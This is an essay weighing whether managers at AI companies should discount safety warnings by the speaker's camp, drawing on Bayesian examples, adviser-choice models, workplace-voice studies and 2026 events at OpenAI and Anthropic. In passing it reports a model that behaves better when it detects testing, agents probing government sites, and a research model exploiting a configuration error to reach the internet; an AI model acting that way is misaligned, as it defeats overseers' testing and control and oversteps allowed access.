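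In the earlier choice between launching and a $500,000 delay, delaying is worthwhile only if the $2 million flaw is more than 25% likely. The manager starts at 10% and plans to launch. An objection from the doom-leaning engineer raises the figure to 14%, so the manager still launches, but an objection from the skeptic raises it to 53%, so the manager delays. Over 1,000 releases, delaying whenever the skeptic objects would cost $38 million and prevent $80 million in losses. Delaying whenever the doom-leaning engineer objects would cost $315 million and prevent $180 million in losses.

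When the precaution is cheaper, the doom-leaning engineer becomes the more useful one to the manager. Suppose a $100,000 outside review would catch any flaw in time for an inexpensive fix. The review is worthwhile if a flaw is more than 5% likely, so at a starting estimate of 10% the manager plans to order one. The skeptic's silence lowers the estimate only to 6.5%, so the manager would still order the review, but the doom-leaning engineer's silence lowers it to 3%, which is enough to cancel it. Over 1,000 releases, skipping the review whenever the doom-leaning engineer is silent would save $37 million and let through ten flaws costing $20 million in total.

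In this example, a manager who is about to launch should ask the skeptic, and a manager who is about to pay for a review should ask the doom-leaning engineer. Each engineer's advice doesn't help with the other decision. This is a reason not to treat a person's credibility as a single score that applies to every decision.

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, use a simple model to work out when to act on an alarm from an alarm-prone source. Each source either knows the truth and reports it, or doesn't know and reports whatever it favors. A warning from a source that favors launching is therefore conclusive. A warning from a source that favors warnings might mean only that the source knows nothing. If the manager is 90% sure that a release is sound and cares only about guessing correctly, the warning should change the guess only if the source would raise a false alarm about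 fewer than one in nine sound releases. With the costs of the launch decision, where a missed flaw is four times as expensive as a delay, the limit rises to one in three. The doom-leaning engineer's 60% is well above both. (The people in Montanari and Nunnari's experiment followed the theory only in part.)

Advisers may differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert with a model in which an adviser can say only yes or no. Suppose a launch is worth 2 to the manager, plus an amount between −10 and 10 that only the adviser knows. To an adviser who dislikes launches, it is worth −7 plus the same amount, so the adviser says no unless the amount is above 7. The manager learns from a no only that the amount is between −10 and 7, a range that averages −1.5. The launch still looks worth 0.5, so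 the manager goes ahead. If the adviser's figure were −4 instead of −7, a no would lower the launch's expected value to −1, and the manager would cancel. The most useful adviser is one who wants the launch exactly as much as the manager does.

Letterie and Swank add that a leader who must persuade someone else has a reason to choose an adviser whose preferences are closer to that person's, because that adviser will be more convincing. A manager who wants a delay, and has to convince executives who don't, has a better chance if the skeptic is worried too.

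Their model assumes that all advisers are equally competent. That is doubtful at an AI company, because Field's survey found that the people who worry most about AI often know the most about safety research. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult an adviser with similar politics, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded adviser, because doing so keeps the better-informed one truthful. The leader drops the better-informed adviser only if the bias grows further. A leader can therefore be better off consulting a more biased adviser who knows more.

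Choosing advisers this way can also keep people from revising their first opinions. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, agrees that advice to change course is of little use from someone who gives it readily. But people who therefore prefer like-minded advisers will mostly hear that they were already right. Opinions can polarize, and if getting information takes money or effort, the bias can become permanent. A manager could make a defensible choice of adviser at every launch and still take years to discover that the company's models were getting more dangerous.

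### Test results

The case for discounting is much weaker when the engineer brings evidence. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of flawed models and 4% of sound ones. A positive result is then 20 times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one, so it raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 69%, whoever ran the test.

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains why a speaker's reputation matters much less once the listener has the evidence. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time that it's on. Someone who knows only that it's night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it's also night shouldn't change that, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the same way, an engineer's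 reputation helps a manager guess whether there is good evidence behind a warning, so it is much less useful once the manager has that evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a difficult step may take thirty years of experience. A commenter on the essay added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

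An engineer's view of AI risk can also affect which results reach the manager. Suppose the doom-leaning engineer was so sure of finding something that they ran ten independent versions of the test and reported only a positive one. A sound model would produce at least one false positive in ten tries about 34% of the time. This lowers the ratio from 20 to about 3, and the chance of a flaw from 69% to 25%. The manager can ask how many versions the engineer ran instead of guessing from the engineer's p(doom), and should ask the same question of a skeptic who reports a clean result.

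### Wrong labels and one-sided corrections

The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it, and a manager who relies on a label may get them badly wrong. Suppose the manager thinks doomers object to 60% of sound releases and assumes this engineer does too, when the engineer really objects to only 10%. The true ratio is 9, so an objection should raise the chance of a flaw to 50%, but the manager puts it at 14% and launches.

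Even a manager who doesn't know which kind of engineer this is shouldn't assume the 60% rate. If the 60% and 10% rates seem equally likely, the manager should use their average, 35%, which puts the chance of a flaw at 22%. That is below the 25% needed to justify the delay, but close enough that a little more evidence, such as the engineer's past record, would settle whether to delay.

A person's rate of objecting also has to be judged separately for each kind of warning. A skeptic who thinks talk of extinction is silly might object to half of all releases because of biased outputs or energy use. Another objection about energy use from that person would deserve little weight, but a warning that the model was deceiving its testers would deserve a great deal.

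The most likely misuse of discounting is to apply it to alarm but not to reassurance. A manager who dismisses the doom-leaning engineer's objection because "they always say that", and then relaxes because the skeptic is satisfied, overlooks that the skeptic is nearly always satisfied. If the two judge independently, an objection from the engineer and silence from the skeptic should together leave the manager's estimate at 9.4%, almost where it started. This combination is also the most common outcome, occurring in 57% of releases.

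Shared assumptions also weaken reassurance. If three skeptics independently had no objection, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 2.6%, but it would stay at 6.5% if all three were silent because they assume a language model is just a tool and can't be hiding anything.

Goldman gives an example of predictable reassurance. A 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may sponsor research on their more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that their studies were wrong. But a favorable result should reassure a reader less when nearly every study from that kind of sponsor is favorable.

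### Measuring a lean without knowing the truth

A listener can't say that someone leans toward alarm without knowing how much alarm is justified. The doom-leaning engineer objects to 63% of releases, which looks excessive if 10% of releases have serious flaws but about right if 60% do. The skeptic objects to fewer than 8%, which looks sensible if the true figure is 10% and reckless if it is 60%. The company will eventually find out which releases had ordinary bugs, but nobody knows the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and that chance is what the camps disagree about. A manager who tries to subtract the engineer's lean on that question is actually measuring how far the engineer's view is from the manager's own.

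This habit can do a lot of damage even when the manager is only slightly biased. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who never learn the truth directly, so they judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Suppose a manager's hunches about AI risk correlate with the truth at only 0.1. The manager knows this, and so expects even a perfect source to match those hunches at only 0.1. But if the hunches also correlate at 0.1 with what skeptics usually say, a source that merely repeats the skeptical line will match them just as well, and the manager will conclude that it's perfect. The paper shows that people can come to trust unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones. Listening to a wider range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because people judge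 the new sources by the same faulty standard.

A group of honest people can split for a related reason. In the computer model of O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017), scientists who want the truth and share unbiased evidence still polarize when they put less trust in evidence from people whose beliefs are further from their own. Under this rule, as described in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), people with similar beliefs learn a lot from each other's evidence, while people who differ greatly may learn nothing from it or even move the other way. These simulations and theorems show that discounting people for disagreeing can keep a disagreement going after the evidence should have ended it, but they don't measure how often this happens in real companies.

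### Trusting people who share one's values

The philosopher Daniel Greco, in *Climate Change and Cultural Cognition*, asks whether it can be rational to trust people because they share one's values. He starts from the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of *cultural cognition*, which holds that people accept someone as an expert on a politically charged question only to the extent that the person shares their cultural outlook. In one of Kahan's experiments, people read either a proposal to fight climate change with geoengineering (large-scale technology for altering the climate) or a call for stricter emissions limits, and then an article about the dangers of climate change. Reading the geoengineering proposal first led people with a pro-business outlook to give the article more credit, and people with an egalitarian outlook to give it less.

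Kahan takes this as evidence that values shape what people believe about facts. Greco points out that ordinary beliefs about who is reliable could explain it. Someone who thinks environmentalists are usually wrong won't learn much from hearing that they are worried about the climate, but has reason to take the danger more seriously if people who propose things environmentalists hate are worried too. The same reasoning gives the skeptic's objection a ratio of 10, and it isn't irrational if the beliefs about who is reliable are reasonable.

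Those beliefs can still be suspect, and Greco offers a way to tell. He calls two facts a coincidence if the best explanation of both just combines a separate explanation of each. Meeting two whiskey distillers in one day is a coincidence if one is visiting a relative and the other came for a sporting event, but not if both are in town for a distillers' convention. Believing in a coincidence is usually harmless, but it is a warning sign if the facts would be a coincidence and a person's believing them is not. Greco imagines a man named Don who thinks that Georgy is dishonest and Houry is incompetent, and sees no connection between these facts. Don holds both beliefs because Georgy and Houry are Armenian and he is prejudiced against Armenians.

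Someone who thinks the people with the right values also happen to be right about the facts may be in Don's position. Greco compares two libertarians who both believe that economic regulations are wrong and have bad consequences. One thinks regulations violate people's rights whatever their effects, so for her it's a lucky coincidence that they also do harm, and she should be suspicious of her beliefs. The other opposes regulations only because of their consequences, so her two beliefs aren't separate.

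The same test works on people who argue about AI. A manager who thinks the risk is low has an ordinary reason to want to build AI quickly. But suppose a manager thinks people have a moral duty to accelerate technology regardless of the risk, and also thinks the people who share this conviction are the best judges of the risk. The moral view gives no reason for the other, so the manager should ask why they hold both. So should an engineer who thinks it is illegitimate for a few companies to build such powerful technology, and who also trusts only the people who agree with this on whether it will kill everyone.

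Most discounting by camp concerns beliefs about risk rather than values. Greco illustrates this case with a voter he calls Team Player, who thinks his party is right about the consequences of every policy in its platform, from economics to science. The policies have little to do with one another, so Team Player should ask how his party got them all right. If he can't find a good answer, he should suspect that he holds these beliefs out of loyalty.

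A general view of AI risk is sometimes closely connected to a warning about one model. If AI systems tend to develop goals of their own, a catastrophe is more likely, and so is a model that behaves well only when it can tell it's being tested. Someone who is right about the risk of catastrophe is then more likely to be right about the model, so a manager with good independent grounds for a view about that risk could reasonably use it to judge whose warnings about the model are reliable. It's much harder to see why being right about runaway AI would make anyone a better judge of whether a launch date is realistic or which executive is lying.

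Greco treats an unexplained coincidence as a reason to examine a belief, and accepts that the belief may survive. He also admits that people who count only their own side as experts can easily know what to think, because those experts mostly agree. A manager who stopped doing this would have more experts to consult and would probably be less sure how dangerous the next model is.

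## The view that authority and money matter more than worldview

On this view, managers often believe a safety warning and launch anyway, because a delay would cost too much or because the person who makes the decision won't allow one. This differs from the assumption, shared by critics and defenders of discounting warnings based on the author's camp, that a warning fails when the manager doesn't believe it. The author's camp may be a pretext, since "that's just what doomers say" is easier to tell an engineer than "we can't afford it". Or the label may result from the warnings themselves, because colleagues start calling people "doomers" after they ask for enough expensive precautions.

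### Believing a warning and acting on it

A manager can believe a warning without acting on it, because acting takes time or money. In the earlier calculation the company bore the whole $2 million loss from a flaw, so a $500,000 delay was worthwhile whenever the flaw was more than 25% likely. But much of the harm from a flawed model may fall on other people, such as customers whose data leaks. If the company would pay only $400,000 of the $2 million, a manager who counts only the company's money should refuse the delay even if they are certain the flaw is real, so being more credible wouldn't help the engineer.

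Cheap requests still succeed. A $2,000 test that allows an inexpensive fix is worth running if the flaw is more than 0.5% likely. In the earlier example, an objection from the doom-leaning engineer raised the chance of a flaw to 14%, and one from the skeptic raised it to 53%. The manager should therefore pay up to about $57,000 to avert the loss if the doom-leaning engineer objects, and up to about $211,000 if the skeptic does. The engineer's camp changes the decision only for requests priced between those amounts. A researcher who studied only very expensive requests would find that camp made no difference, even if the manager routinely gave less weight to objections from doom-leaning engineers.

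The manager may also want the delay but lack the power to order it. Burris et al. (2022) argue that people speak up largely to get something fixed, so they gain more from speaking to someone who can fix it. In their first field study, the link between speaking up and an employee's job performance depended on whether the employee spoke to a boss or a peer, and on how competent the listener was. This is indirect evidence about safety warnings, since an employee's performance can improve while the problem stays unsolved.

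### Predictions about cheap and costly requests

If money and authority decide which safety requests are granted, we would expect a manager to grant a cheap request from a colleague who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, and to refuse an expensive one from a trusted moderate. The expensive request is the better test, because even a manager who gives less weight to concerns from people with a particular view of AI risk should grant a request that is cheap enough. But if credibility were the main obstacle, a trusted moderate who asked for an expensive delay should have a fairly good chance of getting it.

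A single refusal wouldn't show much, because the moderate's evidence might have been weak. The experiment with identical memos from different authors could be extended by having each author request either a $2,000 test or a six-week delay, and by asking managers how likely they think the flaw is. The third view predicts that many managers will refuse the delay even when they think the flaw is likely. If managers instead give lower estimates when the request is more expensive, they are doubting the flaw because acting on it would be expensive, and the expense affects their decisions by changing what they believe.

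If camp is a pretext, the label colleagues give an engineer should also depend on how much the request would cost. They would call the same engineer careful for requesting a test and a "doomer" for requesting a delay. The other two views give no reason to expect this, since in both, colleagues know the engineer's camp before the request is made.

### How managers rate people who challenge them

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but management researchers have studied *voice*, their term for speaking up at work with suggestions or concerns. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for Public Relations describes the three studies in *Upward Communication*.

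Burris collected data from store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants. People who challenged existing practice tended to get worse performance ratings than people who supported it. That could be because supervisors dislike challenges, or because poor performers have more to complain about.

The second study was an experiment, which makes it clearer what caused what. Burris had 45 business students and working professionals play a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in a challenging or a supportive way. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookstores. Again, members who challenged tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

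Asking to delay a launch is usually a challenge, whether the person is worried about AI risk or skeptical of it. If managers at AI companies react as these people did, they penalize skeptics for objecting too, and being an unlikely objector helps a skeptic less than the Bayesian argument suggests.

But the results only partly fit the third view. The 45 people playing managers had no budget to protect or boss to satisfy, yet they still resisted the challenger. Some of that resistance must have come from something other than money, and their ratings suggest that they felt threatened. Some challenges to existing practice also cost almost nothing, such as replacing a bad checklist.

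In three laboratory studies, Whiting and colleagues (2012) varied features of the speaker, the message and the context. They manipulated the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the message offered a solution and was framed positively or negatively, when the person spoke, and whether the organization's norms favored speaking up or keeping quiet. At least one feature of each kind affected how people rated the speaker's performance. Most of these effects were indirect, operating through how much the raters liked the speaker, whether they thought the speaker meant well, and whether they saw the comment as constructive.

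Neither set of studies supports a general figure for how much of the effect comes from the message and how much from the source, because the split depends on what the experimenter compares. Comparing a Nobel laureate with an intern will show a large effect of source, while comparing a polite suggestion with an insult will show a large effect of message. Burris's second study comes closest to isolating the message because it varied how the employee spoke up. But the message also affected how readers saw the source, since they judged the employee who challenged less loyal. An engineer's first costly objection could therefore create a reputation for disloyalty that weakens the second.

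Who is speaking clearly matters too. SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists, has published an overview of research in which managers were more willing to endorse ideas from employees who were expert, credible or high in status. But expertise and status are different from worldview, and none of these experiments compared equally expert and honest speakers with different worldviews. They therefore don't show how much worldview matters.

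Cost can also affect how managers judge the quality of a concern. *To speak up effectively or often* counts feasibility as part of the quality of what an employee says, along with its rationale, novelty and focus on the organization. The paper argues that speaking up often improves the ratings of people whose contributions are good and worsens the ratings of people whose contributions are poor. A manager who considers every delay infeasible may therefore conclude that an engineer who keeps requesting delays has bad judgment, even if every flaw the engineer reported was real.

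### The leaders' own warnings in 2026

Altman and Amodei had warned about the danger for years. In May 2023 both signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2026 they also called for a slowdown, so that year is a rough test of whether disbelief was the obstacle. In late July, employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

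Amodei signed, as did his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, also signed. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28 has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. Nearly half the signers came from the company with the strongest reputation for worrying, so they don't represent the industry as a whole. But an Anthropic manager who dismissed this concern as a doomer's would also have been dismissing the view of Amodei, the company's chief executive.

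On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

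In the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the companies did continue. A great deal of money was also at stake. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

OpenAI did pause training briefly, twice in three months according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first pause came in July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources toward safety. The second pause came in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says it lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, but by Condon's dates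 it lasted about six days. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Both halts followed incidents rather than forecasts. Condon links the second to agents that had acted unexpectedly on federal websites, while Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. An incident is evidence that people in either camp can accept. It also makes continuing more expensive, because lawmakers and customers hear about it. The pauses therefore fit the view that belief matters about as well as the view that cost matters.

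OpenAI and Anthropic kept developing AI even though their leaders believed it was dangerous, which is decent evidence that belief in the danger isn't enough to stop development. It also helps separate the influence of money from that of authority. The leaders had more power to slow their companies than any engineer has, so a lack of authority inside the company can't explain why they didn't.

They may have lacked authority over everyone else. The signers of the July letter wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a signer from OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The US government could in principle have changed that, but President Donald Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. The explanation may be true even though executives have an obvious interest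 in blaming competitors. A chief executive who cared nothing for money might still refuse to pause if doing so would only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

The number of signatures may also overstate how many people believed the concerns. Signing required little, and the signers asked for the means to slow down in the future, not an immediate slowdown. Some may have signed partly because their bosses had. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, which discusses the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lichtenberg (2026) warns that when people copy one another, agreement can look much wider than it is.

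Some executives who accept the danger believe that continuing development is the way to reduce it. According to Fortune, leaders at both companies hope to use more powerful models to work out how to make later ones safe, and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. This belief suits the financial interests of someone about to sell shares, but a person who sincerely held it could take the risk of extinction seriously and still vote against every delay.

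### General agreement and particular objections

People who think camp matters can reasonably reply that the leaders agreed that AI is dangerous in general, while an internal concern is usually about one model. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may think that nearly all of it comes from future systems or from competitors, and that next week's launch is fine. That executive could sign the July letter and still give the doom-leaning engineer's note low priority.

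Altman and Brockman's proposal would make these judgments more important. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The two engineers' warning that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested is directly relevant to that. Someone would have to decide whether the warning is right, and the camp its author belongs to could affect that decision even if everyone had agreed on the threshold.

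A dispute at OpenAI in October shows that people who broadly agree about AI risk can still clash over safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company fired the researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and that they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. By then OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the letter and its chief executive had called for a slowdown. The two sides disagree about whether the firings were over the researchers' conduct, their views or the cost of what they wanted. The argument over how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, the group it formed in 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people, shows a similar gap between endorsing a goal and paying for it.

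### How camp could affect who gets authority

A colleague's camp may also influence whether they get the power to say no. NC State (2025) describes a field study and a scenario experiment on how leaders respond to their employees. The researchers predicted that leaders would feel threatened by employees who voiced challenges and give them less power, and would see employees who voiced support as sharing their goals and give them more. The results mostly supported these predictions.

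Worldview may affect who gains authority. If doom-leaning employees challenge launches more often, they may get fewer promotions, and after ten years the person who approves launches will probably be someone who rarely objected to one. When that person turns down a doom-leaning engineer's request, an observer will see a senior employee overruling a junior one and conclude that authority decided it. A study comparing engineers of equal rank would also miss the effect of worldview, because it occurred earlier, when the company chose whom to promote.

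Anthropic is a counterexample, since people who worry a great deal about AI run it. But they got that authority by leaving OpenAI and founding a company, so their success is weak evidence that worried employees can rise under leaders who disagree with them. Still, Amodei was senior enough at OpenAI to negotiate over the Microsoft deal, so his views hadn't kept him out of power there.

Promotion records could help show whether employees are held back by their camp in the AI risk debate or by objecting to launches. A company could compare doom-leaning and skeptical employees who had similar jobs and performance and had objected equally often. If the doom-leaning employees still rose more slowly, their camp would be the likelier reason. If both groups rose at the same rate, the company would have been penalizing people for objecting, and doom-leaning employees would have been promoted more slowly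 overall only because they objected more.

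## Experiments on how people judge experts and critics from another camp

People can discount a concern because of the speaker's camp only if they weigh the same words differently depending on who says them. Psychologists have studied this for decades in experiments about climate scientists, used-car inspectors, scholarship applicants and foreigners who criticize Australia. None of these experiments seems to have described a speaker by their view of AI risk, so applying them to the manager and the two engineers takes some guesswork.

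### Judging an expert by the conclusion

Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people recognize experts partly by shared values. He tested this with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman in a 2011 paper, *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They asked 1,500 US adults to imagine that a friend was making up their mind about a disputed risk (climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns) and planned to read a book on it. Participants saw the author's impressive academic credentials and a short excerpt, then rated whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The credentials stayed the same, but the excerpt called the risk serious for some participants and played it down for others.

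When a climate scientist said the danger from climate change was real, only about a quarter of people with hierarchical and individualistic values accepted him as an expert, compared with nearly nine in ten people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he said the evidence was too uncertain to draw that conclusion, the first group was more likely to accept him than the second.

Kahan and his colleagues varied the scientist's position but never told participants which side he belonged to, so the result doesn't show discounting by camp. Our two engineers wrote nearly the same note, so a manager who reacted like these participants would think less of both of them and might decide that the skeptic had turned into a doomer.

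It can also be reasonable to think less of a scientist for reaching an unlikely conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and is 80% sure that a scientist is a real expert. Experts get such questions right 90% of the time, and impostors 50% of the time. If the scientist endorses the claim, the reader should become less confident in the scientist's expertise (59% instead of 80%) but more confident in the claim (34% instead of 10%). So a reader who gives the scientist a low rating hasn't necessarily ignored what the scientist wrote.

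Critics have also questioned the theory's broader prediction that telling the public about a scientific consensus will only drive people further apart. *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, 2017) argues that this prediction has largely failed. The article replies to Kahan's criticism of van der Linden's own research, so it isn't neutral. If it is right, people who reject a single scientist may still respond to hearing how many scientists agree. Similarly, a manager who distrusts one engineer might take notice if eight of the ten people on the testing team reached the same result.

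### How expertise amplifies a bias

Birnbaum and Stegner did vary the source. Their used-car experiments, in which a friend's bias mattered more when the friend was an expert, tested three accounts of how people allow for bias. The one that fitted best is the *scale-adjustment model*:

judged value = [w₀ × first impression + w₁ × guidebook price + w₂ × (inspector's estimate + bias correction)] ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

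Each w is a weight, and w₂ rises with the inspector's expertise. The correction is positive for a friend of the buyer, who may talk the price down, and negative for a friend of the seller. w₂ multiplies both the estimate and the correction, so giving an inspector more weight also increases the effect of the correction for bias.

The two rival models are just as plausible at first sight. People might work out a price and then adjust it for bias by a fixed amount, regardless of the inspector's expertise. Or they might treat bias as a separate piece of information that counts for less when the inspector is very skilled, much as a patient might overlook a brilliant surgeon's conflict of interest.

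In the first four experiments, 121 psychology students each judged 293 combinations of estimates and guidebook prices. Some set the most a buyer should pay, some the least a seller should accept, and 70 estimated a fair price. Expertise amplified bias in all three groups, and only two of the 70 showed the opposite pattern.

With the weights Birnbaum and Stegner estimated for the fair-price group, the model predicts how people would value a car that has a guidebook price of $550 and that an inspector values at $500. If the inspector is an expert mechanic, the predicted judgment is about $538 when he is the buyer's friend and $481 when he is the seller's, a gap of $57. If he is an ordinary driver, the predictions are about $537 and $503, a gap of only $34.

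Neutrality also increased the weight students gave an expert's estimate, but not an ordinary driver's. With the guidebook price set at a weight of 1, a neutral mechanic's estimate had a weight of 4.33, while that of a mechanic who was a friend of the buyer or seller had a weight of 2.63 or 2.77. So the students both corrected a biased expert's estimate and gave the corrected figure over a third less weight than a neutral expert's.

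Suppose a manager treats warnings in the same way, starting with a 10% estimate of the chance of a flaw and giving that estimate a weight of 1. A new hire, with a weight of 1, and the company's leading safety researcher, with a weight of 4, each put the chance at 50%. If the manager thinks neither has a lean, the new hire's warning alone raises the estimate to 30%, and the researcher's alone raises it to 42%. If the manager considers them doom-leaning and subtracts 20 points from each warning, the estimates are 20% and 26%. The label therefore lowers the estimate by 10 points for the new hire's warning and 16 for the researcher's. If the label also reduced the researcher's weight from 4 to 2.5, roughly the loss of weight the mechanics had, the estimate after the researcher's warning would be about 24%.

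The researcher loses more influence than the new hire but still ends up with more. A company that discounted its doom-leaning experts in this way would still give their views some weight, but it would lose the most insight from the people who had the most to teach it. This matters because Field's survey suggests that a company's greatest experts on safety may also be the most likely to carry the label.

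The correction can also make a mild warning lower the manager's concern. If the researcher says 25%, the manager subtracts 20 points, weighs the remaining 5% against their own 10%, and ends up at 6%. That makes sense if the researcher really does overestimate by 20 points, since someone so prone to alarm would normally have given a higher number. If the researcher has no such bias, the manager has mistaken good evidence of danger for evidence of safety.

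Applying these findings to AI risk assumes that people adjust for a colleague's worldview as they adjust for a friendship. The students knew exactly which way each friend would lean, and they were pricing imaginary cars, so nobody's work or reputation was under attack. Birnbaum and Stegner also saw a hint that people gave extra weight to a buyer's friend whose estimate was unexpectedly high, at least when they were judging on the seller's behalf. An inspector's friendship may therefore matter less when the estimate goes against the friend's interests.

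### Honest people with a lean

Five studies in Wallace, Wegener and Petty's *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020) support separating bias from dishonesty. Two experiments clarified the difference, and the other three showed that perceived bias by itself lowers a source's credibility and persuasiveness.

A manager can therefore sincerely tell the doom-leaning engineer "I know you believe this" and still give the warning less weight. The engineer might try to prove their honesty, for example by sharing every log and admitting the test's weak points. That is good practice, but the manager doesn't doubt their honesty. If the manager thinks the engineer sees danger everywhere, having the skeptical engineer read the same logs would probably help more.

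Wallace and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers treated the two ideas as one, which would help explain why so few had studied bias separately. The five studies show that people react to perceived bias, but whether they overreact depends on how biased the speaker really is.

### Warnings that go against the speaker's side

A skeptic's objection should count for more under the likelihood-ratio argument, because skeptics rarely object. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) tested how people react when a speaker takes an unexpected position, and found that the reaction depends on whose interest the speaker goes against.

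Sixty-six students read the opening of an essay by "Bill Johnston" about who should get a university scholarship. Bill was Black, and his parents hadn't attended the university. In some versions, he argued either that he deserved the scholarship or that another finalist did. In others, the scholarship would go to a group, and he argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The participants were all white, and none had alumni parents, so they didn't stand to gain either way.

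Bill surprised participants when he argued against his own interest or his group's, but they trusted him more only when he argued against his own interest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he recommended the other finalist and 0.83 when he recommended himself. They rated it at 0.87 when he argued for the other group and 1.36 when he argued for his own, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up with 48 people, which added a white writer with alumni parents, the ratings were almost identical (1.42 and 1.38).

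Petty and colleagues suggest that a person who goes against their group can look both fair-minded and disloyal. A skeptic of AI risk who raises a safety concern might be seen the same way, especially by fellow skeptics.

Surprise had a different benefit. In another experiment, 288 students read a full article proposing that one of the two groups should be able to earn free tuition through a service program. Some got strong arguments, such as that the savings would help the university recruit Nobel Prize winners. Others got weak ones, such as that the savings would pay for paint and shrubbery. These are their average opinions of the program, on a scale from 1 to 9:

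| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Writer favors his own group | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| Writer favors the other group | 5.94 | 4.65 |

Readers hardly distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the writer took the expected side. When he took the unexpected side, strong arguments did much better, which suggests that people were reading more carefully.

If managers behave this way, they will read a skeptic's warning carefully. That helps a skeptic who has good evidence, but not one who has only a hunch. In the Bayesian calculation, by contrast, the skeptic's objection alone was enough to justify a delay.

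Readers who had guessed what the writer would say reacted about the same way to a good case as to a bad one. Defenders of discounting say that the manager should give little weight to the engineer's bare objection but full weight to the engineer's test results, a distinction these readers didn't make. This is worse for the doom-leaning engineer, because a manager who thinks "of course they'd say that" may skim the note and miss the test results that should have changed the decision.

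Petty and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on how much they enjoy thinking hard. Those who scored above the median read carefully and preferred strong arguments whether or not the writer had surprised them. Among the rest, strong arguments scored higher than weak ones when the writer was surprising (6.07 to 4.45) but slightly lower when he wasn't (5.00 to 5.35).

Trust can also make people less careful. Earlier experiments reviewed by Petty and colleagues found that people trusted speakers who argued against their own self-interest, and then examined those speakers' arguments less closely. If an engineer objects to a launch that would earn her a large bonus, her colleagues may reasonably believe she is sincere and then miss a bug in her test.

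An AI camp differs from the groups in these experiments because its members share a belief rather than an obvious interest. Black students benefit from free tuition for minority students, whereas an engineer who expects AI to be deadly doesn't gain if that turns out to be true. Petty and colleagues also measured surprise and persuasion in different people, so they could only infer that surprise caused the careful reading.

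### Criticism from outsiders

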